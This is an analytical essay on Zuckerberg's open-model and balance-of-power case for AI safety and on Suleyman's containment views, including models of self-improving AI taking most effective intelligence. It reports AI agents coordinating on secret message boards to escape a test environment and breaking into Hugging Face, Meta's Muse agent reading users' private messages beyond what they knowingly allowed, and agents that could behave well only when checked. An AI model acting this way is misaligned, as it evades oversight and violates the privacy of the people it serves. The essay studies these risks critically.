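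In the letter, Zuckerberg also argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, as some people hoped. He reasoned that America's adversaries are good at espionage, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies are far from secure enough to prevent theft. He thought closing models would leave the leading ones with a few big companies and those adversaries, while universities and start-ups went without.

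He may well be right that secrecy would not stop the most capable governments. But a government would still have to succeed in stealing the model, and the theft would give it only to that government, while a release also gives it to every criminal group that wants it. If a company's security is too poor to prevent theft, that is also a reason to improve it.

Developers can copy a closed model's abilities without stealing its weights, which helps Zuckerberg's case. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this, according to Chan (2026) in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*. Zuckerberg wants to protect the practice on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

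By October 2026, China had less need of Meta's open models. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) calls Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by some margin, but still behind the best Chinese ones. Without it and one other new American model, Lambert writes, more than 20 Chinese open models would be better than the best Western one. This gives Meta a better defence of releasing Muse Spark Open than anything in the letter. Anyone who wants a powerful model with no supervision can already download a stronger one, so Meta's adds little to what they can do. The same defence would not apply to a model stronger than any other available for download.

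Finally, Zuckerberg argued that open release would keep a small number of companies from holding all the power over AI, and he has since developed this into a broader theory of how to keep AI safe. Open weights make people less dependent on the developer, but people still need computers to run the model, and Meta has kept some control through its licences. From Llama 2 onwards, companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission to use the models, and Muse Spark Open also has limited commercial terms. Even if open release prevents a concentration of power, that benefit has to be weighed against the chance that one of the many new users does something terrible.

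Zuckerberg openly gave business reasons for releasing Llama's weights. Apple's rules had restricted what Meta could build for Apple devices, and he didn't want to depend on another company's AI in the same way. He argued that if other companies adopted Llama, they would build tools and design chips for it. Meta had already saved billions by publishing its data-centre designs, because suppliers standardised on them. He also expected competition to stay so close that Meta would not lose a large lead by giving away any one model.

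He also pointed out that Meta, unlike its closed rivals, did not rely on selling access to models for its income. That was less clearly true by 2026. Meta now offers developers a service for using its models in their own software, and Zuckerberg wrote in August that people who want more computing power will be able to pay for it through an auction. Meta would have had good reasons to release Llama even without his safety argument, though that does not make the argument wrong.

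### From Llama to Muse

| Date | Model | What Meta did with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | First Llama | Shared with approved researchers; leaked |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Released |
| April and July 2024 | Llama 3 and 3.1 | Released |
| April 2025 | First Llama 4 models | Released |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Kept closed |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Released |
| 2 September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Had not decided at launch |
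| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Kept closed |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open, a version of 1.2 | Released |

Even before the letter, Zuckerberg had allowed for an exception. He said in an April 2024 podcast interview that Meta would not release a model if what it could do had changed significantly and releasing it seemed irresponsible. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, recalled the remark 15 months later, when Zuckerberg appeared to be using that exception.

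In *Personal Superintelligence*, a short Meta memo of 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was now in sight. He warned that it would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He also reported that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improving themselves, slowly but undeniably. That might be the sort of change he had in mind in 2024, though he didn't make the connection.

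In *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models*, Bellan (2025) saw the wording as a sign that Meta was changing its release policy. Zuckerberg played this down on a call with investors the same day, saying that Meta had always released some models and kept others, according to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* He said Meta was selective because models were becoming too large for most people to use and because real superintelligence would raise serious safety concerns. The first reason is unrelated to danger, and it looks weaker now that Meta advertises Muse Spark Open, which is twice the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model, for use on a desktop.

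Muse Spark was the first model in a new family from Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Zuckerberg had set up in 2025. Meta released it in April 2026 but kept its weights closed (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Four months later, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", and the company released Muse Glimmer the same day. Glimmer is a 30-billion-parameter model, distilled from Muse Spark, that runs on a personal computer. Its licence allows almost any use.

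Axios reported that Meta also promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks". Meta released them on 15 October, a little over nine weeks later. By then Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer close to Meta's best model, as Meta had launched the more capable Muse Spark 1.3 six weeks earlier. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta also launched Muse Wonder on 12 October and said it had reached the frontier of AI.

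Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, then said that Meta does not usually open-source its best models, for reasons of safety and capability, but plans to keep releasing good ones. IT之家's *Meta首席AI官汪滔：不会开源最强模型，但会继续发布优秀开源模型* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, calls this the opposite of what Zuckerberg had said on a podcast five weeks earlier. Zuckerberg had said it was extremely dangerous for competitors to train more advanced models and not make them public.

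The two statements may be compatible. In his August essay, Zuckerberg's worst case was a lab that trains powerful models and keeps them for itself. Meta can avoid doing that by letting the public use Muse Wonder, even if it keeps the weights secret. But OpenAI and Anthropic also sell access to models whose weights they keep secret. If public access is enough to avoid the danger, labs no longer need to release weights to satisfy the safety argument.

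### When Meta would hold a model back

In April 2024 Zuckerberg gave a condition under which Meta would not release a model, but he set no threshold for what would count as a significant change and left the judgement to Meta. Outsiders could therefore hardly tell whether Meta was following the condition.

His letter three months later made his position less clear. He considered a future in which AI lets individuals create entirely new harms, which would surely be a significant change, and concluded that wide deployment would be safer. In April he had treated a large jump in ability as a reason to withhold a model, but in July he treated it as a reason to deploy one widely. He could consistently believe both if some abilities help defenders more than attackers and others do the reverse, but then he would need to say which abilities fall into each group.

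There is little sign that Meta applied the condition when it withheld Muse Spark's weights. In August Zuckerberg gave an organisational reason, writing that releases would resume "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running". The order of events also counts against a safety explanation. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* describes even the first update, in July, as a significant upgrade, and in October the company released the weights of a later version. If the original Muse Spark had been too capable to release, its successors should have been too. Meta may have needed the extra six months to develop better safeguards, but Zuckerberg did not give that reason in his essay.

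Wang's policy is closer to a rule, and it has real advantages. If Meta releases only older models, it can first see how people misuse the closed versions. Defenders can also use the newest model, while attackers who want to avoid supervision have to use an older one. But this protection depends on some people having better AI than others, which is what Zuckerberg hoped open release would prevent. In August he called even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable". Holding back its best models for longer would give Meta more protection against small attackers but do less to spread power.

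The policy also doesn't depend on what a model can do. Meta's second-best model could be dangerous too, and its best model today will soon be its second-best. Meta's safety framework is meant to fill this gap with thresholds based on a model's risk. Meta tested Muse Spark Open against them and reported that the model met the requirements for release.

Zuckerberg has been much less definite about biological and chemical weapons. In the August essay he wrote that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused serious trouble with them. He admitted that there are few precedents, and said that if harmful examples begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". A company with a closed model could restrict or withdraw it after the first serious misuse, but if the misused model was one Meta had already released, Meta could change its plans only for later models.

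## Mark Zuckerberg's argument that balance of power keeps AI safe

Mark Zuckerberg's 2024 case for open release relied on the idea that people with similar AI systems would keep one another in check. By the summer of 2026, he had turned that idea into a general theory of AI safety. He published a short version in the Wall Street Journal in late July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). Meta published the full essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, on 10 August.

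Zuckerberg argues that no AI can serve everybody's values at once, so nobody should try to build a single AI that is good for all of humanity. He thinks companies should instead give each person a superintelligent agent that works for that person. People with competing interests would then hold one another back, as they do in markets and democracies, and no individual, company, government or AI would become strong enough to dominate the rest. If he is right, humanity can be safe without a perfectly good AI.

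Zuckerberg also draws encouragement from history, writing that people have feared each great advance and have come out of it with more prosperity, health and freedom. Axios remarked that he was comparing AI with earlier inventions while AI systems were breaking out of their sandboxes and exchanging information on message boards. His account of the past is broadly fair, but it is weak evidence about extinction, because people could truthfully say the same thing right up until an advance caused it.

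### Why no single AI could be good to everyone

In July 2026 Zuckerberg called it "literally impossible" for one benevolent superintelligence to be aligned with everyone, as Knapp reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI* (2026). In the August essay he argues that people want incompatible things, so an AI that decided for all of them would have to favour some values over others. If half the parents at a school want to keep standardised tests and half want to abolish them, even a perfect AI cannot satisfy them all. More time for engineering would not help, because the conflict is between people.

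Zuckerberg also distrusts anyone who offers to hold great power for other people's benefit. *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post that grew out of a discussion with Sam Altman, makes a similar case. It credits America's survival over 250 years to checks and balances, since not all its presidents have been exceptionally good or wise. It argues that developers should build the distribution of power into AI from the start, because centralised means may never lead to a decentralised future. This concern about concentrated power is the most persuasive part of Zuckerberg's argument, because even if a lab built a perfectly obedient superintelligence, the rest of the world would still depend on the goodwill of whoever gave it orders.

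But Zuckerberg's premise is too weak to support his conclusion about catastrophe. Parents who disagree about tests all want their children to live. An AI could reliably avoid killing people or taking control away from them while leaving thousands of moral disagreements unsettled, because that is a much lower standard than being benevolent to everyone.

Zuckerberg also writes as if people had to choose between one central superintelligence and billions of personal ones, but some of his critics want neither. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, called for governments to pause advanced AI and steer developers towards tools that people can control, Chan and Ortutay reported. Zuckerberg's main objection to slowing down is that other countries would get ahead. He writes that falling behind in AI would almost certainly be a bigger national security problem than any specific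 problem in its development, which, taken literally, includes the loss of human control he discusses a few paragraphs later.

### Lawyers, hackers and biologists

Zuckerberg supports his theory with thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose. If everyone had one, neither side would have a better lawyer, and courts would decide more cases on their merits than they do now, when one side can often afford much better representation.

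This works partly because a court already exists, with a judge who applies the same rules to both sides and a ruling the loser has to obey. AI systems competing for control of the world's computers might have no such court. Zuckerberg also plans to auction extra computing power, so if an AI lawyer does better work when it can think for longer, the richer side will still have the better lawyer, though perhaps by a smaller margin than today.

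Zuckerberg applies the same reasoning to hacking. He argues that one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and fix the flaws in every system. He notes that Hugging Face used widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities after its security incident. In the long run, he expects superintelligence to make most of the world's code verifiably secure, which would give defenders a decisive advantage.

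In the near term, though, he relies on the authorities having an advantage rather than on equality. As in 2024, he counts on them having more computing power than criminals, and now sometimes better models too. He wants labs to give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, and to lend it engineers, so it can protect critical systems before the models are released to the public. He concedes that the government may need "some period of advantage".

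These proposals are sensible, but they make safety depend on the government being ahead, and elsewhere in the essay he warns that governments could use AI to become tyrannical. He answers that early access for the government should not delay access for everyone else. That would keep the government's head start short but leave less time for repairs.

The essay has no thought experiment about biology, where equal access would work less well. Suppose everyone had a superintelligent virologist. Meta's apps have more than 3.6 billion users (Paul, 2026, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*). If one in ten million of them wanted to start a pandemic, that would be 360 people. Everyone else's virologists could help design vaccines but could not prevent the first infections.

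Zuckerberg suggests that biological attacks have been rare because, unlike cyberattacks, they seldom make money. That may explain why criminal gangs avoid them, but it is less reassuring about people who simply want to kill, few of whom have had the necessary skill until now. He prefers controls on harmful materials because he expects physical goods to be easier to regulate than knowledge. He may well be right, but these controls restrict what people can get, which is the approach he resists for AI.

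The journalist Casey Newton criticises this part of the argument in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*. He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a Meta competitor whose chief executive favours a slower pace. Newton writes that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of how people distribute power, when the problem is whether they can control the systems they are building. He adds that Zuckerberg never explains how he would handle a harm "we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic.

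The first complaint is a little unfair, because Zuckerberg devotes a section of the essay to keeping control of superintelligence. The second is harder to answer. Zuckerberg wants some precautions in advance, including more work by labs to reduce the biological risks of their models. But he is willing to change strategy after harmful examples emerge, and that change would come too late if the first example were a pandemic.

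### Agents that serve their users

Zuckerberg defines alignment as serving each user's goals within legal and safety limits. This follows from his premise that no set of values suits everyone, which implies that a company should not train its own values into everybody's agent. He gives the example of a leading model that refused to help someone write a letter to a school's prospective parents because it considered standardised testing unethical.

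However, an agent can serve its user well and still harm other people. A fraudster's agent that writes convincing lies helps its user achieve a goal, and only the legal and safety limits would stop it. Everyone else's protection therefore depends mostly on those limits, and somebody has to choose them. Meta would still be training a central set of values into its agents, though a smaller set than Zuckerberg thinks its rivals use.

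Zuckerberg also argues that wide adoption would show that alignment had succeeded, because people will not trust agents with sensitive information and important tasks if those agents act against their interests. Once billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, he writes, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests".

Adoption on that scale would be real evidence, since billions of users would find more faults than any team of testers. But they would find only faults that appear in ordinary use. The AI agent that learned to go to a particular place instead of collecting a coin would have satisfied users until somebody moved the coin. An agent that could recognise when people were checking its work might satisfy users for much longer.

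Zuckerberg promises a fully private mode in which even Meta cannot see what people share with their agents. This mode would protect users from surveillance by companies and governments, but it would also make misuse harder for Meta to detect. Elsewhere in the essay, he wants labs to help the police identify people who try to misuse AI. He does not explain how a lab could identify someone who does so in the private mode.

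Zuckerberg relies on these agents to limit existential risk. Many agents with different users would "check and compete with each other", and labs whose models had different values would provide a further check. An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 suggests that agents might cooperate instead. Platformer reported that OpenAI's agents used secret message boards to coordinate their escape from a test environment, and recreated the boards after the company deleted them. Zuckerberg could fairly reply that those agents all came from one lab, whereas he wants a variety of agents with competing goals. But billions of personal agents might run on only a handful of models, and agents running on the same model would share its faults.

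Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, agreed with Zuckerberg's goal but not his plan. According to Shimabukuro (2026), Goertzel objected that a balance of power among a system's users is different from a balance of power over the system. If everyone's agent runs on Meta's computers, Meta can change all the agents at once.

Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future thinks Zuckerberg is right that open-source AI is important, but told Chan and Ortutay that only Meta would benefit if everyone used its systems. Meta is also one of five companies that own two-thirds of the world's computing power, as Yank-Jacobs pointed out in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom* (2026).

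Zuckerberg accepts part of this criticism. He wants there to be several leading labs, and he writes that no one, himself included, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. For that reason, he is giving Meta's independent directors a say over safety criteria.

### Most of the compute, but not most of the intelligence

Zuckerberg concedes the most when he writes about recursive self-improvement. He thinks a self-improving AI system could overtake everyone else combined by learning to get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, out of each gigawatt. But he also thinks that once AI systems can improve themselves, any lab that does not devote a lot of computing power to self-improvement will fall behind. His solution is for Meta and like-minded companies to build so much computing power that they can keep up and still devote "the significant majority" of it to people's own goals.

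His own figure shows why that may not be enough. Suppose that a self-improving system uses a fraction f of all computing power and is k times as efficient as the AI that everyone else uses. Its share of all effective intelligence is

share = fk / (fk + 1 − f)

If people get 80% of the computing power, f is 0.2. With k at 100, the system has 0.2 × 100 = 20 units of effective intelligence against 0.8 for everyone else, or about 96% of the total. To hold its share to half, people would have to limit it to 1/101 of the computing power, or about 1%. Meta's AI infrastructure has passed five gigawatts, according to *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), and 1% of five gigawatts is only 50 megawatts.

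In the essay, Zuckerberg first writes that people must direct most of the intelligence, then proposes to give them most of the computing power. By September he was mentioning only computing power. Having most of the computing power means directing most of the intelligence only if the self-improving system is no more efficient than the agents people use.

That could happen if labs shared the gains. Suppose the system discovers a more efficient method and the labs build it into everyone's agents. Then k falls back towards 1, and 80% of the computing power again provides 80% of the intelligence. The outcome depends on how far ahead the system gets before the agents catch up:

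| System's lead in efficiency | Share of intelligence with 1% of compute | With 5% | With 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 4 times | 4% | 17% | 50% |
| 10 times | 9% | 34% | 71% |
| 100 times | 50% | 84% | 96% |

If efficiency rises 100-fold over a year at a steady rate, and people's agents are two months behind, the system is 100^(2/12), or about 2.2, times as efficient as they are. With 20% of the computing power, it would hold about 35% of the intelligence. If the agents are six months behind, the system is ten times as efficient and would hold 71% with the same computing power.

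So Zuckerberg's plan could work if labs passed on improvements quickly. But they would then be putting AI-invented methods into billions of agents within weeks, with little time to check them. The longer they spent checking, the further ahead the self-improving system would get.

Effective intelligence is a crude measure. It leaves out that people would still control the buildings and the electricity supply, which would give them some advantage. But the formula might overstate the strength of a large number of weaker agents, since a hundred average chess players cannot beat a grandmaster by pooling their ideas.

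Zuckerberg also suggests that several labs might achieve recursive self-improvement at around the same time, and that their systems could then check one another if some or all of them were benevolent. But he adds that people may have no way to count on a superintelligence being benevolent if they do not direct it. Without benevolence, rival systems might restrain one another and still not protect people. They would also have to arrive close together, because at the same rate of progress a six-month lead is a tenfold advantage.

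Zuckerberg wants all labs to watch a self-improving system's objectives and their own ability to control it, and to "coordinate and adjust appropriately" if they see any sign of harmful behaviour. This is a real commitment to caution, but it helps only if the signs appear in time for people to act on them. He is also asking labs to slow down together just when, by his own account, each has the most to lose by doing so.

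Zuckerberg also does not think it inherently harmful for an AI to direct its own goals, even goals that many people do not share, as long as the balance of power favours people. By his own figures, that balance would be very hard to keep. Lichtenberg reported in *Superintelligence is arriving* (2026) that Zuckerberg's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, was warning by November that humanity may lose control.

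Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, calls the essay "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy". The description fits this passage, where Zuckerberg's answer to the danger of superintelligence is for Meta and others to build more data centres, but it is too harsh on the essay as a whole.

### Customers and lawsuits

According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a three-step safety plan in September 2026 that included a slowdown coordinated between companies and countries, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Jensen Huang of Nvidia said companies could solve safety problems themselves and did not have to choose between speed and safety.

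On 15 September, Zuckerberg (2026) wrote that every lab has the incentive and the ability to move at whatever pace safety requires. He cited pressure from customers and the "significant liability" that labs face if their models cause harm. He thinks that trust and alignment are becoming the most important differences between agents, and that a lab that neglects alignment will therefore fall behind. He added that any lab can bring in independent evaluators, as Meta already does in several areas, or commit most of its computing power to serving people.

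In August, Zuckerberg accepted that taking more time over new risks may be safer when American labs are more than a few months ahead. But his September post, which said any lab could hold back from self-improvement by itself, is hard to reconcile with his August essay, which said a lab that did so would inevitably fall behind. Both claims can be true only if the customers a lab gains through caution are worth more to it than the speed it would gain from self-improvement.

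Liability is a weak incentive when the possible damage is greater than a company could ever pay. As an invented example, suppose that a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $50 trillion in damage, which is an expected loss of $50 billion. If the company can pay at most $1.5 trillion, its expected payment is at most 0.1% of that, or $1.5 billion. Now suppose that a delay costing the company $10 billion would remove the danger. The delay would prevent $50 billion in expected damage but save the company at most $1.5 billion. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but insurers can run out of money too, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

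Zuckerberg could reply that customers prefer products they trust, and that they punish small failures long before a large one occurs. Suppose the fault behind the $50 trillion disaster would first cause 20 embarrassing incidents, each costing the company $500 million in lost business. Fixing the fault before those incidents would save the company a further $10 billion, enough to cover the cost of the delay.

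Something like this happened at OpenAI. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company introduced stricter security for a new model, Astra, and paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet the standard, Platformer reported. OpenAI did this under its own safety rules, without waiting for an agreement between labs. But Newton writes that OpenAI's models had already been scheming on secret message boards for months, so the warning was not especially early. The reply also assumes that a company will fix the underlying fault, but it may be cheaper to fix only what customers can see.

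Zuckerberg's example is Meta's delay of several months in releasing Muse, a personal agent that it launched for adults in early September, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). The delay probably set Meta back in such a competitive market, so it is fair evidence that a lab will sometimes slow down on its own.

The evidence since the launch is mixed. Paul reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described Muse doing things they had not wanted. One employee who had never discussed banking with Muse received two bank balances among its usual messages about fishing weather. Muse reminded another to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, though she did not recall giving it access to other apps. Meta called such incidents isolated and said Muse had made up many of the messages that seemed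 to belong to other people. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real.

Reuters reproduced the Signal problem with help from staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute. On an Android phone, Muse read the messages through its permission to see notifications. On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots and accessibility settings. Even verifiably secure code might not have prevented this, because Muse used permissions that people had granted during setup without realising what they allowed.

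Customers do not seem to have punished Meta much. By 18 November people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times, and around a quarter of those with accounts were using it each day. Many of them could not have known about the faults that employees had reported internally. Meta's terms of service also hold users responsible for what the agent does, which may weaken the legal incentive Zuckerberg describes. In his favour, employees noticed the problems within weeks, and Apple changed its operating system that month to give people more control over how agents use their data. This sort of correction may be good enough for faults that people can notice and survive.

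According to Newton, four US states are seeking $1.4 trillion in penalties from Meta in cases related to the dangers its platforms pose to children. But these claims come after billions of people kept using the platforms for years.

Two weeks after the September post, the leaders of America's largest AI companies signed voluntary safety standards at the White House (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). Zuckerberg had begun thinking about the idea at a state dinner the week before, according to a source in Gold's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (2026). Yank-Jacobs credits him with writing the statement and calls it toothless. Zuckerberg was therefore willing to join a voluntary common commitment, under which a lab that breaks its word mainly risks losing customers and being sued.

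## Mustafa Suleyman's call for containment and rejection of doom

Mustafa Suleyman, now chief executive of Microsoft AI, has argued since 2023 that people must be able to stop AI, whereas Mark Zuckerberg hopes to make it safe by giving it to everyone. Suleyman has repeatedly warned that AI could escape human control, but he has also dismissed talk of extinction, and he runs a team trying to build superintelligence. Most of what he has said is more consistent than it first appears. The weakest part is his promise to stop, because he has not explained what would make him do so.

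### The containment problem

Suleyman was running the start-up Inflection AI when he published *The Coming Wave* with the writer Michael Bhaskar in September 2023. He told Marketplace (2023) that containment means being able to slow down or even stop a technology at any stage of its development or use. A company can no longer meet this demanding standard once it releases a model's weights.

In the book he argues that people have hardly ever contained a technology for long. If a technology is useful, people want it, makers compete, and the price falls until almost anyone can have it. The Ottoman Empire held back printing for centuries but eventually allowed it. He counts nuclear weapons as the main exception, though only a partial one. About 80 years after the first bomb, only nine countries have them, partly because they are expensive and difficult to build and partly because governments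 have worked hard on treaties. Few of these limits apply to AI. A model is a file that can be copied, researchers publish many of their methods, and companies and governments are afraid of being left behind.

Suleyman insists that containment must be possible anyway, because the alternatives are bad. He expects AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of living things) to let a few people do damage that once took an army, and he thinks AI may also act in ways nobody intended. Governments might respond by putting everyone under constant surveillance, which he also regards as a disaster. He does not think societies can give up new technology either, since they need it to support ageing populations and deal with climate change. These are reasons why people need containment, but they do not show that it is achievable.

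Suleyman's ten measures start with technical work in the laboratory and extend to governments and the public. He wants technical safety research on the scale of the Apollo missions, and independent audits of AI systems. Governments would use choke points, such as the few companies that can make advanced chips, to gain time. They would also regulate developers, hire more people who understand the technology and sign treaties. He asks critics to help build AI, companies to accept duties beyond profit, engineers to admit their failures openly and the public to press for change. The last measure is to make the others reinforce one another. Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) reported that he was trying to persuade Silicon Valley and Washington that governments should license powerful AI to ensure humanity's survival.

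Even together, these measures would not meet Suleyman's definition of containment, which requires the ability to stop AI at any stage. They would slow its spread and give people more time to learn how to control it, a smaller but worthwhile aim. They would also need the cooperation of leading developers, including Suleyman himself. VentureBeat noted in an interview about the book that his company, Inflection, had raised $1.3 billion that June.

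### "A completely bonkers distraction"

Less than two weeks after the book came out, Suleyman told MIT Technology Review that "the existential-risk stuff has been a completely bonkers distraction". He said there were "101 more practical issues" to discuss, naming privacy, bias, facial recognition and online moderation, according to Fortune (2023).

Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with his other statements. That same month he was campaigning for licences to prevent a permanent loss of control over AI, which is an existential risk. In May he had signed the same statement on extinction risk as Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz.

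He may have been objecting mainly to the timing, since he seems to have expected useful AI agents soon and dangerous ones much later. In 2023, an interviewer from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers, asked him about a similar puzzle. Suleyman had said that within about two years an AI might pass his proposed "Modern Turing Test", which requires it to turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling things online. Yet he had also suggested that nobody would need to slow AI down for perhaps another ten years. He replied that the early version would still need some human help, for instance to register a company and manage its bank account.

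He also disliked how people talked about the subject. In his experience, officials who had barely heard of AGI knew the story of the AI that turns the world into paperclips. They found it absurd and concluded that AI safety did not concern them. He advised campaigners to talk about misuse instead of superintelligence. VentureBeat also found him impatient with what he called "knee-jerk bad takes" about AI.

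Suleyman could consistently fear a loss of control and still think that talk of extinction was premature and bad politics. But "completely bonkers" went further than that, and his judgment about timing looks worse in hindsight, since three years later, by September 2026, he was asking the leading labs to coordinate. He had already changed his view of the problem's importance by November 2025, when he called finding reliable ways to contain and align superintelligence "the urgent challenge facing humanity in the 21st century". He had called the people working on that problem in 2023 a distraction.

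### Humanist superintelligence

That line comes from *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), an essay he published on 6 November 2025 to announce Microsoft's new superintelligence team. Fortune (2025) reported that a revised contract with OpenAI had just removed a cap on the size of the models Microsoft could train.

Suleyman begins by asking how anyone could contain or align a system designed to keep getting smarter than people, and writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer. Because the system would go on improving, every lab, start-up and government that had one would have to keep it contained and aligned forever.

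An example with invented figures shows how hard that would be. If a lab had a 1% chance each year of losing control of such a system, the chance of at least one failure over 50 years would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. If 20 labs each ran the same risk independently, the chance would be about 18% in a single year and 87% within ten. Not every failure would be a catastrophe, and labs would learn from one another's mistakes. Still, the way this risk accumulates makes it understandable that Suleyman would rather not build a system that people must guard forever.

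Suleyman proposes to build a more limited humanist superintelligence, which would work on particular problems, mostly in particular fields, with real restrictions on how much it could do by itself. According to The Register's *Microsoft's superintelligence plan puts people first*, it could not have total autonomy, improve itself or set its own goals. It would always be subordinate to people, whose long-term interests would come before any research plan. Around the same time, he described superintelligence without such bounds as an "anti-goal", something developers should avoid.

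Suleyman's best example is medicine. Microsoft built a system that correctly diagnosed 85% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with about 20% for doctors. Such a system could save many lives without having a bank account, long-term plans of its own or the freedom to copy itself to other computers. If most of the benefits of superintelligence are like that, people could have them without creating the sort of agent that worries them. Suleyman's limits would also restrict what a system can reach after deployment.

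The limits may be less secure than they look. The medical system is an orchestrator, a program that guides language models through a diagnosis, and it got its best results with o3, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The system was narrow because Microsoft gave it a narrow job, but o3 could do many others. A company or a thief who stole the model could remove such a limit as easily as the company added it.

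Suleyman's other examples are broader too. He wants everyone to have an AI companion that helps them learn, act, be productive and feel supported, which covers most of life. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) is sarcastic about the idea that restricting a superintelligence to certain fields will ensure its good behaviour. It also quotes Suleyman's forecast of AI with "human-level performance on most, if not all professional tasks". Such an AI would not be limited to a single field, although a company could still offer each customer only part of its abilities.

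The limit on self-improvement is the most doubtful, since Suleyman told Axios that same month that Microsoft was pursuing self-improvement. The two statements would be consistent if he meant that AI may help improve AI while people direct each step. But the limit would then depend on how closely people supervise the work, and he has not said how much supervision is enough.

Competition makes all of these limits harder to keep. Suleyman admits in the essay that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely, and that companies and governments would have to coordinate to prevent this. Semafor's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* judges his concern about safety to be genuine, but adds that Microsoft's business customers also need closely controlled AI. That gives Microsoft some reason to accept the limits even if its rivals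 do not, at least until customers start to prefer agents with fewer limits.

### The promise to stop

In December 2025, Suleyman told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing any system with "the potential to run away from us". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief* reports that he called containment and alignment "red lines" that a superintelligent product would have to meet before release. In a copy of the interview from Movistar Plus+ (2025), he presented this as Microsoft's position and cited the company's 50-year reputation for being careful.

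Few executives in Suleyman's position have publicly promised as much, and the promise to stop development is more useful than the red lines for release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test, and a company that checks for danger only before releasing a product could miss an incident like that.

But the pledge has no test attached to it. Almost any very capable system has some potential to run away, so Microsoft would need to decide how much is too much. Suppose that 1% of advanced models are dangerous in this way. Microsoft has a test that catches 90% of the dangerous ones but also raises a false alarm for 5% of the safe ones. A model that sets off the alarm then has about a 15% chance of being dangerous:

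0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

Most people would want Microsoft to stop at a 15% chance that a model will run away, though its engineers could truthfully say that the alarm was probably false. A model that passes still has the potential to run away, with a chance of about 0.1%, so under a strict reading of the pledge Microsoft would have to abandon it too. Suleyman presumably does not mean that, but he has not said at what probability between the two he would stop.

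Suleyman has also not said who would decide. In the November essay he asked how people could be certain of keeping control, "and who makes that assessment?", but did not answer. Microsoft's safety framework has a more formal rule for pausing, and the company's board and chief executive could overrule him whether he chose to stop or continue. Zuckerberg has at least named a group, Meta's independent directors, to approve his company's safety criteria. Without a named judge and a test, outsiders could not tell whether Microsoft had kept Suleyman's promise, and he would have to interpret it himself when stopping was most expensive.

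### Containment before alignment

In January 2026 Suleyman argued that the industry was confusing containment with alignment and doing them in the wrong order. "You can't steer something you can't control," he wrote on X, in a post quoted in the news report *Microsoft AI CEO*. Unless containment comes first, he added, alignment is "the equivalent of asking nicely". LatestLY, an Indian news site, covered the warning on 11 January. He was using "containment" in a narrower, more technical sense than in his book. His November essay describes alignment as making the system "care" enough about people not to harm them.

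There are good reasons to put containment first, as Suleyman does. Containment is easier to check than a model's goals. Engineers can find out whether a computer has an internet connection and whether a switch cuts its power. They cannot yet look inside a model and confirm that it has the right goals, and good behaviour in tests may not be enough to show that it does. Containment also allows for mistakes. If a contained model turns out to have bad goals, its developers can retrain it, but they may not be able to retrain one that has escaped.

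Suppose that a model has a probability m of having dangerous goals. If it does, it has a probability c of getting past its containment. The chance that a model with dangerous goals gets loose is then

P(escape) = m × c

If m is 10% and c is 5%, the chance is 0.5%. With no containment it would be 10%, so containment makes the model 20 times safer without any progress on alignment.

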